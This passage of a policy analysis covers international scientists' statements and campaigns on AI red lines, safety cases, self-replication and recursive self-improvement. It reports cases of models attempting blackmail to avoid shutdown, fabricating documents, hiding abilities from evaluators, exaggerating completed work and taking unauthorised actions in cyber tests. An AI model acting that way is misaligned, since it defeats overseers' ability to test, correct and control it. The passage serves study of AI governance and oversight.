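The third demand was for investment in systems that are "safe by design", with safety built in from the start rather than added to a finished model. Yao explained the difficulty that week in an interview with the business news service Yicai, saying that AI safety, unlike traditional algorithm design, lacks theoretical guarantees (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). A computer scientist can often prove that a sorting algorithm will put any list in order, but nobody can yet prove anything comparable about how a large language model will behave. The Shanghai AI Laboratory was working on a small part of the problem, the formal verification of code written by AI agents. That could show that a program meets its specification, but it would reveal little about the agent that wrote it.

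Unlike the Venice group, the signatories did not say how large this investment should be. The Venice group had proposed global funds for safety and verification research, financed by states, companies and philanthropists, that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development.

### Who signed

IDAIS lists 32 signatories. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has won the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize in Physics. Two other Turing laureates, Bengio and Yao, also signed. Another signatory, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had argued after Paris that frontier risk needed its own process.

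Some of the Chinese signatories were close to government. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, and Wei Kai and Hu Naying worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Staff from the academy joined the second Singapore meeting a year later. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is listed as a prominent attendee but not as a signatory, although two of his laboratory's research scientists signed.

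Few signatories worked for companies that build frontier AI. Sam Bowman was on the technical staff of Anthropic, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety advised xAI, and Zhu Yibo had co-founded the Chinese developer Stepfun. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba signed. Larger Chinese companies had been more visible 16 months earlier in the Beijing statement of 2024, which made milder claims about existing systems. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed that statement but not the Shanghai one.

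### Why deception calls for outside checks

A safety test is useful only if a system behaves in the test much as it will in use. A bridge carries the same load whether or not an inspector is present, but developers cannot rely on such consistency from a model that can tell a test from ordinary use and act differently. The developer will wrongly conclude that a dangerous ability is absent if the model hides it, or that the model is well aligned if it behaves well only during tests. Ordinary measurement errors can point in either direction, but both of these errors make a dangerous model look safe to release.

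More tests of the same kind do not solve the problem, because the model may recognise those too. The developer needs other grounds for confidence, such as knowledge of how it built the system and safeguards that would work even if the model misbehaved. The Venice participants had called for a "safety case", a term used in other branches of engineering for a structured argument that a design is safe. For models above a set level of capability, they wanted "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community". States could require independent experts to approve the case before the developer deployed the model or even continued to train it. Including training matters because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it.

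This standard is very demanding. The Venice participants also wrote that the science needed to control very advanced systems did not yet exist. If so, no developer could honestly produce a high-confidence safety case for such a system, and a government that applied the standard strictly would have to refuse permission. Critics could fairly call that a moratorium in effect. Supporters would answer that aircraft makers face the same rule, and that a company unable to show its product is safe has no special claim to an exemption.

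The demand for outside checks responds to two problems. A developer that has spent heavily on a model has a financial incentive to interpret ambiguous test results in its favor, and a government that restrains its own companies will worry that a rival is secretly letting its companies continue. In Venice, the participants had suggested addressing both problems with software that keeps an audit trail, verification mechanisms built into AI chips, and auditors with access to a company's staff, systems and records. States could also make access to their markets depend on compliance.

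These tools are better at checking developers than at checking models. An auditor can establish that a company ran the tests it claims, and chip-based mechanisms might one day reveal an undeclared training run. Neither shows whether a model will deceive someone in the future, so a red line on actions is hardest to verify for deception, the case that worried the Shanghai group most. The Venice statement partly addresses this with early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability that trigger stricter scrutiny before a system comes close to a red line. Applying these thresholds doesn't require predicting what a model will do, but it does require testing its capabilities, and a model that hides its abilities could test below a threshold it has already passed.

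### The evidence in 2025 and since

The signatories supported their claim about existing systems with examples and case studies. Some of the most striking results public at the time came from a developer's own safety work. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its latest model, Claude Opus 4, had tried to blackmail its creator when told in a safety test that it would be shut down, according to *Artificial intelligence is facing a crisis of control*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, examined an early version of the model and found that it had also fabricated legal documents to try to undermine its developer's intentions. That version engaged in more strategic deception than any model tested before it, according to *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,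 which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

Hinton offered a theoretical explanation in his speech at the World AI Conference. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) reports him saying that people are building agents to complete tasks, and that these agents "will want to do two things": survive, and achieve the goals people give them. On this view, an agent would want to survive without being programmed to, because it cannot finish its task once it is switched off. This is a reason to expect the blackmail result to recur in other models, but it gives no estimate of how often.

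The evidence available in mid-2025 came mostly from artificial situations, which testers often design to bring out bad behaviour. It supported the statement's wording on capability and propensity, if "propensity" means a tendency under some conditions. It provided little information about how often such behaviour occurred in ordinary use.

Later findings made the testing problem more serious. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, found existing safeguards insufficient, partly because models could recognise tests and conceal their abilities, according to Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can't ignore* (2026). In the same week Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which Apollo felt unable to judge. Tests showed that the model was good at telling evaluations from real use and "not consistently forthright about this awareness". This lack of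 openness matters more to the Shanghai argument than the awareness itself, because testers could allow for a model's awareness of a test if the model reliably admitted it.

Evidence of deception in ordinary work also accumulated. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by MIRI, wrote in 2026 that current AI systems regularly exaggerate what they have done, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not. This deception need not involve a plan to escape control. A simpler explanation is that developers have rewarded work that looks good. Better checking of finished work may be enough for an agent that cuts corners, but an agent that behaves well only when someone is checking is harder to deal with.

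On 4 August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled cyber evaluations, according to Dong (2026). The tests caused no known harm. Unauthorised actions are not always deceptive, so the figure is better evidence about control than about deception. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua, used the findings to argue for much the same thing as the Shanghai signatories.

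By August 2026, the evidence for the statement's claim about existing systems was stronger than in July 2025. But compulsory testing before deployment, one of its proposed remedies, looked weaker, because the results would have been less reliable than the signatories had reason to hope when they proposed it. That strengthens the case for their other two demands, outside verification and safer designs, although neither was ready for use.

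### Trust between rivals, and its limits

The argument for holding a series of private meetings is that people make awkward admissions more easily to colleagues they know. Of the 32 Shanghai signatories, 21 had signed at least one earlier IDAIS statement. They had kept meeting while China's DeepSeek released a model that shook financial markets worldwide and intensified competition between China and the United States. Over four meetings, they moved from a general call for coordination to a shared claim that AI systems in both countries needed limits.

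After their discussions, the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and to executives of Chinese technology companies, according to IDAIS. On 24 July, while the dialogue was still going on, Hinton met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC*, 2025). Chen belongs to the Politburo, the party's 24-member leadership body. Yao and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also attended. Hinton later met a vice minister of science and technology and told him that AI "must remain under human control".

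The scientists did get access to officials, at least in China, but it is harder to say what the access achieved. Concordia AI notes that the official accounts of Hinton's meetings leave out which risks he discussed. Chen spoke in general terms about combining development with safety. IDAIS mentions no comparable session with American officials after the Shanghai meeting, and a dialogue between rivals is much less useful if only one government hears the result.

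The small number of signatories is another weakness. Half of the 14 members of the steering committee for the 2026 Singapore Consensus had signed the Shanghai statement, according to the list in Casper and Mindermann, so a minister who receives both documents might mistake them for independent expert judgements. The fact that two-thirds of the signatories had signed before can be read as proof of trust or as proof that the organisers keep inviting people who agree. Scientists who think the danger of losing control of AI is exaggerated had little reason to attend.

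The organisers can reply that they kept the group small on purpose. A meeting open to all views would probably have produced another text like the Paris declaration, and the group was not entirely closed, since 11 of the 32 had never signed an IDAIS statement before. Who signed the claims also has no bearing on whether they are true. The later findings on deception and control came from developers, testing organisations and a British government institute, which did not need the Shanghai group's approval.

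The signatories also could not commit any government. Fu Ying had left office, and the two researchers from the ministry's institute could not make policy. In China, however, experts and officials are closely connected. The day after the dialogue ended, Hinton, Yao, Bengio and Xue Lan spoke at a safety session that the China AI Safety and Development Association organised at the World AI Conference. The association presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, and an official of the state planning commission confirmed at the session that the association's founders had government support. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, sees the association as evidence that concern about AI safety can spread across political systems, though it takes a different form in each country.

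The IDAIS meetings were only one way that concern could reach the leadership. Zheng Nanning, an engineer who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, told the World AI Conference that systems in charge of their own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He had not spoken publicly about such risks before, and he is not among the IDAIS signatories. Xi Jinping's first known mention of loss of control over AI came in July 2026. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among China specialists published at Stanford, found it unclear whether he meant what safety researchers mean by alignment.

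The dialogues had little effect on international documents. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites the Oxford and Beijing statements in footnotes. But the claim that some systems already deceive reappeared two months after the Shanghai statement in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which its supporters took to the UN.

### The London statement of 2026

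IDAIS met for a fifth time from 17 to 19 April 2026, at the Royal Society in London. The Safe AI Forum organised the meeting with Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). All four founders attended. The participants' main concern was now that criminals, terrorists or lone individuals would use AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

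The scientists expected groups with very limited resources to acquire some state-level cyberattack capabilities "within the next year", and thought that some damage was already likely. Frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They saw the same pattern in biology, on a slower timeline. The English text appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang* (2026). It does not contain the words "deception" or "red line", and loss of control appears only in the last paragraph, as one of the broader risks ahead.

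For a government, though, the London demands were easier to act on than those from Shanghai:

- **Thresholds for release:** governments and developers would jointly set levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and a delayed release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".
- **Early access for defenders:** developers would let trusted security teams use a model first, so that they could repair weaknesses before its wider release.
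- **Graded oversight in biology:** authorities would get early access to the riskiest models, under a system resembling the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.
- **Screening of synthetic DNA:** countries would coordinate compulsory checks on orders for genetic material.

The first of these proposals fully qualifies as a risk threshold. The participants thought delays were especially important for models that anyone can download. They also said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, and called for arrangements to share information about threats between the leading AI countries.

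The change of subject probably made agreement easier, because it relied on the shared interest in stopping criminals that Ó hÉigeartaigh had noted after Paris. Governments can also test for hacking skill more directly than for a tendency to deceive. But the two subjects are connected, because a developer testing whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold still needs the model to show its full abilities.

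## Prohibitions agreed by governments: the Global Call for AI Red Lines

The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make those red lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", according to the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Neither the Singapore Consensus nor the Shanghai statement gave governments a deadline. The signatories' deadline left a little over 15 months to decide what to prohibit, turn the prohibitions into working rules and arrange enforcement.

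### How the campaign began

Three organisations ran the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, which advises governments on AI policy; and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded. CeSIA had already tried to get frontier risk discussed around the Paris summit. Its executive director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026), lists a safety symposium there, with speeches by Russell and Bengio, and an official side event. The summit's declaration contained no red lines, although according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, thousands of citizens and experts had made "clear and enforceable red lines for advanced AI" a priority in the summit's public consultation and in a civil society poll.

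After the summit, some of the CeSIA team thought they could finish the call in ten days. Segerie expected it to take longer but was still "off by an order of magnitude". By the launch, seven months after Paris, the organisers had 20 partner organisations. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call on 22 September 2025 at the high-level meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025).

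The organisers planned a fuller presentation three days later at UN headquarters, during a meeting of AI Safety Connect, a group that brings policymakers and researchers together. *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Bengio was a keynote speaker there. He also told the UN Security Council about the call that week. The campaign therefore had access to decision makers from the start, which is the easiest of the four tests to pass.

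At the launch, the signatories included more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations. Ten of the people were Nobel laureates and nine were former heads of state or ministers. By mid-2026 the organisers counted more than 300 people and 90 organisations, including 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award.

The signatories included many people beyond the scientists who had met in Singapore and Shanghai. Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Xue Lan signed, as did the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia. Another signatory, Ahmet Üzümcü, had experience enforcing a ban as the former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, both supported the text, although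 their governments rarely agree.

Some signatories worked for the companies that any agreement would have to restrain. They included Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is also on the later list, and the Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. But the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* pointed out. The employees' signatures show that some senior people at these three companies wanted limits, but the signatures did not commit the companies to accepting them.

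### Why the organisers thought rivals could agree

The organisers describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Jessica Galissaire had complained in similar terms after Paris, because the minimum that sixty countries share may be a platitude. The organisers think states can agree on a firm minimum if it covers only a few acts. Even governments that disagree about growth, privacy and free speech want to avoid an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can stop. Such a narrow ban also leaves all other uses of AI legal, so a government gives up little by accepting it.

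A government may want to avoid a disaster without wanting a ban, for example if it trusts its own developers to stay in control and wants limits only for its rivals. The Call's organisers cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 as proof that enemies can cooperate, but that treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons and asked the others not to acquire them. A ban on dangerous behaviour by frontier AI would instead mainly bind the countries that lead in developing it.

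The organisers divide red lines into forbidden uses and forbidden behaviours. A ban on a use applies to people, so a police force may not run AI surveillance of a public square even if the software can do it. A ban on a behaviour applies to the design of the system, which must not do the forbidden thing even when its user asks. For example, an AI agent that looks after someone's home must not track the neighbours, even if that would help it guard the house.

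Forbidden uses and forbidden behaviours also need different enforcement, as Russell and eight colleagues explained in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). A court can punish a person for a forbidden use afterwards, as it does for other crimes. For a forbidden behaviour, regulators may also have to set design requirements before release, particularly if the harm would be severe or irreversible.

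The campaign's website gives examples of both kinds, many with a precedent:

| Proposed red line | Kind | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Letting AI systems decide to launch nuclear weapons | Use | The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans must stay in control |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Use | All 193 UNESCO member states adopted a recommendation against them in 2021 |
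| Helping people develop weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions ban the weapons themselves |
| Uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Behaviour | OpenAI's own framework requires a halt to development above a critical level of hacking ability, until safeguards are specified |
| Replicating or significantly improving themselves without human authorisation | Behaviour | Chinese and Western scientists proposed a ban in Beijing in 2024 |
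| Operating beyond anyone's power to switch them off at once | Behaviour | Experts and campaign groups endorsed a duty to terminate such systems in 2018 |

Other examples include autonomous weapons, AI systems that pose as people, sexual images of children, and mass manipulation by systems more persuasive than human experts.

Governments had already accepted the principle behind the first three rows. The precedents for the last two, which deal most directly with loss of control, come from scientists and campaigners. The organisers can fairly say that they built on precedent, but they had the least official support on loss of control, the subject that had brought many of the scientists to New York.

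### Turning "no self-replication" into a rule

Russell and colleagues proposed that a good red line should prohibit behaviour that people can define and measure and that almost everyone finds plainly unacceptable, and that it should apply in the same way everywhere. They put "No self-replication" first in their list of examples. This rule is easier to define than a ban on "power-seeking", which might cover an agent that merely asks for a faster computer, but it still needs a good deal of work before an inspector could use it.

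#### What counts as a copy

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, the scientists in Beijing had included both exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities". Including new systems closes an obvious loophole, but it also covers much of ordinary AI research, where one model helps to build the next. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on testing AI systems, uses a narrower definition, under which an agent replicates itself if it deploys a complete working replica on other machines without human supervision. The replica must include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the application code and the software environment in which they run.

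An inspector can check each of these parts, but still has to distinguish forbidden copying from normal operations, because cloud services automatically start extra copies of a model when many people are using it. *AI governance through global red lines* recommends describing one clearly acceptable case and one clearly unacceptable case, then working through the cases in between until little ambiguity remains.

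An engineer who orders ten more copies of an agent is clearly within the rule, while an agent that sends its weights to a rented server its operator doesn't know about has clearly broken it. A harder case is an agent that has permission to "keep the service running" and decides to copy itself to a second data centre. Regulators could settle this by requiring a person to approve the number and location of copies in advance.

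#### What level is acceptable

The level for the act itself is zero, because one unauthorised copy could make more. But no test can show that a probability is zero. Suppose testers run an agent *n* times in an isolated network and it never replicates. If its true replication rate per run is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 copies a day for an agent that people start a million times daily. To show a rate below one in a million, testers would need about three million clean runs.

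This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. They won't if the model recognises them, and attackers search for instructions that work rather than choosing them at random. A regulator would therefore want an earlier risk threshold as well. For instance, it could require stronger security for any model that, when told to by testers, can complete the separate steps of replication, such as obtaining its weights, renting a server and starting the copy.

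The first choices of these numbers will be rough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, contains many numerical limits that its drafters describe as guesses. They suggest that a real treaty might omit such details. The Non-Proliferation Treaty omitted them, and each country settled its inspection arrangements separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

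#### Who checks, and what follows a breach

The developer would have to make the case that its system is safe, and someone else would have to check it. Experts at a meeting in London in December 2025 discussed licensing independent organisations to do this, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). A government would set the acceptable level of risk, the licensed organisation would test the model against it, and a developer that failed could lose its licence to operate. Product-safety certifiers already work roughly this way. Developers that can choose and pay their own certifier may pick the most lenient one, so the authority that licenses the certifiers would have to repeat some of the tests itself.

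If a model fails a test before release, the developer should have to redesign it and should not be allowed to release it as it is. After release, Russell and colleagues want monitoring that can trigger an automatic shutdown, backed by fines or liability. If a model has copied itself, however, shutting down the original doesn't stop the copy, so the rule would also need to require the developer to report the breach at once and cloud companies to search for the copy and remove it. These post-release measures would not work well for downloadable models, which nobody can recall, so nearly all the protection for those has to come before release.

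The three words then become a rule roughly like this: nobody may deploy an agent until a licensed tester has confirmed that its rate of unauthorised replication is below a set limit, and any complete copy that runs without a named person's approval triggers shutdown, a search and a suspended licence. An inspector could apply that rule, though current systems might not be able to satisfy it. On whether developers can prove that their systems will not cross a given line, *AI governance through global red lines* concludes that for many systems based on large language models, "probably they cannot". It argues that the standard, as with nuclear power stations, should depend on what humanity needs for its protection and not on what developers can currently achieve.

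That argument is reasonable if the danger is as great as the organisers believe. But such a standard, like the safety cases proposed in Venice, could keep most advanced agents off the market, which undermines the claim that red lines require little of governments. A government that had agreed to the phrase might well refuse to adopt the standard.

### Objections to the call

Transformer noted at once that the signatories had not said what the red lines should be. The organisers confirm that the campaign endorses no particular line, and say that scientists and diplomats should define the lines together. Leaving them undefined made it easier to gather signatures, because people who disagreed about individual prohibitions could still agree that there should be some. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus explained in *AI red lines* that he signed because governments had done too little about the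 risks, although he could not fully endorse the word "soon" in the text's warning about superhuman AI and disagreed with its description of what current models were doing.

The drawback was that governments received no draft to accept or reject, and familiar phrases were too imprecise to take its place. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), "meaningful uplift", which policymakers use for AI help with biological weapons, refers to a real concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Russell and colleagues admit that even "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define, since the same answer may be useless to a beginner and decisive for a trained chemist.

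The organisers held six workshops in five countries over six months. They report that the same six subjects came up independently at each: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. They regard this as a sign of convergence, but it is a weak one, because the same campaign convened the workshops and participants can agree on a subject without agreeing on a rule. The London workshop brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, and The Future Society warns that the red lines it lists from the discussion "do not represent full consensus".

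Two narrower efforts may have been more useful. In March 2026 CeSIA and the research organisation FAR.AI brought together staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers to compare their companies' risk thresholds and discuss harmonising them. In the same month the OPCW, which had begun to list possible misuses of AI in connection with chemical weapons, reported on them. The first effort started from the companies' existing written thresholds, and the second from a treaty already in force.

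#### Human rights and catastrophes in one agreement

The call covers engineered pandemics and loss of human control, but also disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations. This breadth helps explain why Ressa, Stiglitz and the head of Reporters Without Borders signed. It also let the organisers point to prohibitions that governments had already accepted, such as those in UNESCO's recommendation and the EU's ban on social scoring.

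A red line on surveillance fits badly with the argument that red lines are the least that rivals can agree on. No government wants an AI system to escape, but governments disagree about which kinds of surveillance are legitimate, and some would be prohibiting their own practices. Participants in London recognised that human-rights lines are harder to establish in a world with many non-democratic states. Russell and colleagues found a similar difficulty with discrimination, which fails their test of universality because countries protect different groups. Mass unemployment does not fit the argument at all, because it would result from millions of lawful decisions to buy a useful product rather than from a single act that a treaty could forbid.

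The organisers could answer that a narrower call would have had less support, and that they never asked for a single treaty covering all the lines. They suggest, among other options, starting with a group of willing countries. If governments negotiated the lines separately, a dispute about policing would not delay a rule on self-replication. But the call does not specify which lines should come first, and a government that dislikes one of them can use that objection as a reason to delay the rest.

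#### Who would enforce the lines

There was no world authority for AI. The organisers propose enforcement at three levels. A treaty would stop companies from moving to the most lenient country. National regulators would license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations. An international body like the IAEA would check that countries and companies comply. The organisers suggest that the existing network of national AI safety institutes could do some of the technical work.

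Their historical examples show how much such an international body matters. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate, the OPCW, which oversaw the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining. AI would be harder to inspect than chemical weapons in at least one respect, because a model's weights can fit on a few portable drives. The large data centres that train and run frontier models are easier to find, but participants in London warned that more efficient methods could reduce the computing power a dangerous system needs.

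The organisers also mention the 1997 landmine ban to show that a coalition can make binding rules without the largest military powers, but this example supports their case less than the others do. A country that gives up its landmines makes its own fields safer, whatever the United States does. But most countries don't build frontier AI, and an agreement among only those countries would not control any frontier models. The London participants therefore described coordination between the United States and China as a prerequisite for any universal line on loss of control. Transformer had expected American opposition to be the main obstacle. A year after the launch, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported.

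Military secrecy would be a problem even with American support. Participants in London expected governments and companies to invoke national security, claiming that superficial human oversight was enough and that winning the race against a rival was in everyone's interest. They also thought it would be hard to tell whether an officer had evaluated a system's recommendation or approved it automatically.

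The organisers expected less than the operational agreement with robust enforcement that they demanded. Under their suggested timetable for 2026, countries would endorse some initial red lines at the summit in India in February, and a consultation would follow at the UN's Global Dialogue in July. By the end of the year, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of ministers would start them. The experts in London were more cautious still. They broadly agreed that governments should not wait for a treaty and should write red lines into public procurement, financing and the rules for particular industries, or adapt model laws to their own countries. That plan looks more realistic than the deadline, though it would leave gaps wherever a government chose not to take part.

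### From many red lines to one

The campaigners' later appeals covered fewer dangers. On 22 October 2025, a month after the launch in New York, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build such systems safely and controllably. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

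Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Yao and Mary Robinson signed both texts. But the new statement also attracted people from opposite ends of American politics, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. It had almost 65,000 signatures by the end of the month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and the institute listed 134,015 by June 2026. In a poll the institute published, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. The statement was aimed at the public as much as at diplomats, and it set no deadline.

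The argument for this simpler demand is that separate bans on hacking, replication and weapons advice might not constrain a system much more intelligent than the people enforcing them, so it would be safer not to build one. But nobody can measure whether a system outperforms all humans until it exists, so regulators would need an earlier warning sign to act on. The signatories also did not say who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support would be enough.

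Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition", but it does fit how the proposal would work, because the prohibition would end once its conditions were met, whereas a red line holds under all circumstances. The proposal is closer to the safety case that the IDAIS participants had wanted in Venice, with the public having a say as well as the experts.

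#### The Rome Declaration

In July 2026 a more traditional group of peace campaigners took up frontier AI. Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met at the Vatican from 14 to 16 July. Pope Leo XIV had published an encyclical on AI two months earlier. Santos, who had signed the Global Call, also signed the resulting Rome Declaration (The Elders, *Humanity at the Threshold*, 2026).

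In *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), participants in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. They also declared that nobody should start, and no government should permit, "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" without the means to monitor and, if necessary, halt it. The declaration gave recursive self-improvement its own clause, whereas it had been half of one example on the Global Call's website.

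Under this wording, a company could keep one employee in the process to approve each step and say that its research was not fully automated. A treaty against "reckless" integration would similarly let each nuclear power decide whether its own integration was reckless. However, the participants did state a much clearer rule, that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

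The Global Call had named acts to forbid but had not asked anyone to slow down. The Rome participants asked governments, companies and international organisations to make a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" possible, with shared verification and evaluations. Within two weeks, more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders made a related request in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security policy group, thought the Rome text was "a useful starting point" whose value depended on governments turning its principles into rules.

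#### The statement of September 2026

CeSIA and The Future Society returned to the General Assembly in 2026 with a shorter list. On 24 September, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), the three organizations asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". The statement argues that this should come first because AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and systems that improved themselves would widen the gap, leaving less time to deal with every other risk.

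By then the organisers had an official text to build on, since more than 27 heads of state and government had called that week for AI to remain under human control. The campaigners welcomed this and proposed what should follow. They noted that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits" on self-improvement, and wanted governments to use those limits to establish a common threshold that outsiders would verify. They also made three institutional demands:

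- **An authority with enforcement powers:** developers would have to show it that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, including systems that only their own staff use.
- **Independent auditors:** they, and not the companies, would decide what to test and would be free to publish the results.
- **Plans for a crisis:** companies would report serious incidents quickly and publicly, and governments would prepare an international response, including ways to shut systems down.

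The campaigners answered two of the objections to the original call by naming a first priority and describing the enforcer in more detail. Covering internal use is particularly important for self-improvement, which would happen inside the companies. Russell and colleagues' rules for certification before deployment could miss it entirely.

In other ways the demand had shrunk. The campaigners asked for a limit that could move as the science improved, which is a risk threshold rather than a red line. They mentioned the original deadline, but now wanted governments to open negotiations, with just over three months of 2026 left. There were also far fewer signatories, with 22 organisations and nine individuals by 28 September, though the statement was then only four days old. The Future of Life Institute was among the organisations. In *We must pressure AI companies*, its policy director, Mark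 Brakel (2026), responded to the leaders' call on 28 September by urging pressure on the companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

The new priority is also harder to define than self-replication. Whether a copy is running on another machine is a yes-or-no question, but AI systems can do 10%, 50% or 90% of the work on their successors. Participants in London had pointed out that this automation had already begun and that any cut-off would look arbitrary. AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) made similar points, and were divided over red lines for automated research. One observed that even a compiler, which turns code into machine instructions, makes improvements of a kind.

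Another interviewee said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it. For example, governments could require a person to approve every training run. An auditor could easily check this in a company's records, but AI systems might still have designed the run, written the code and recommended the approval.

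## The view that safety was pushed to the margins

Scientists kept frontier risk under discussion after Paris, but some worried that the discussion had moved to the wrong places. Summit texts are among the few documents in which heads of government make commitments on AI. If scientists focus on their own statements, governments can welcome that work and still leave frontier risk out of the texts they sign.

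Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet made a version of this argument soon after the Paris summit, in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. They called the summit "a setback for global AI risk management" and feared that governments would neglect the subject for years. Banners in the main hall had read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Campos and Touzet suggested that future summits have a separate track for frontier AI, and that a new forum might be necessary if that failed.

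They took the idea of a separate track from *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), a policy memo published a month before Paris. It proposed that a core group negotiate on the most capable systems while a much larger group discussed how AI could serve the public. It listed 16 possible members of the core group, including the United States, China and the EU, and recommended that the leading companies take part. Yoshua Bengio, Xue Lan and Brian Tse were among its 30 authors, though not every author endorsed every recommendation. All three went on to support the Singapore or Shanghai texts, so people who hold this view may support the new venues even though they object to treating them as a substitute.

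### What a summit offers that a scientists' meeting does not

Bodies such as the G7, the OECD and the UN dealt with AI in general. According to Velasco and colleagues, the summits were the only forum dedicated to the most capable systems. Heads of government attended, which gave their officials a reason to reach agreement in time. Their attendance also encouraged companies to take safety more seriously, which strengthened the companies' safety teams. Regular meetings created deadlines, such as the one companies accepted in Seoul for their safety frameworks.

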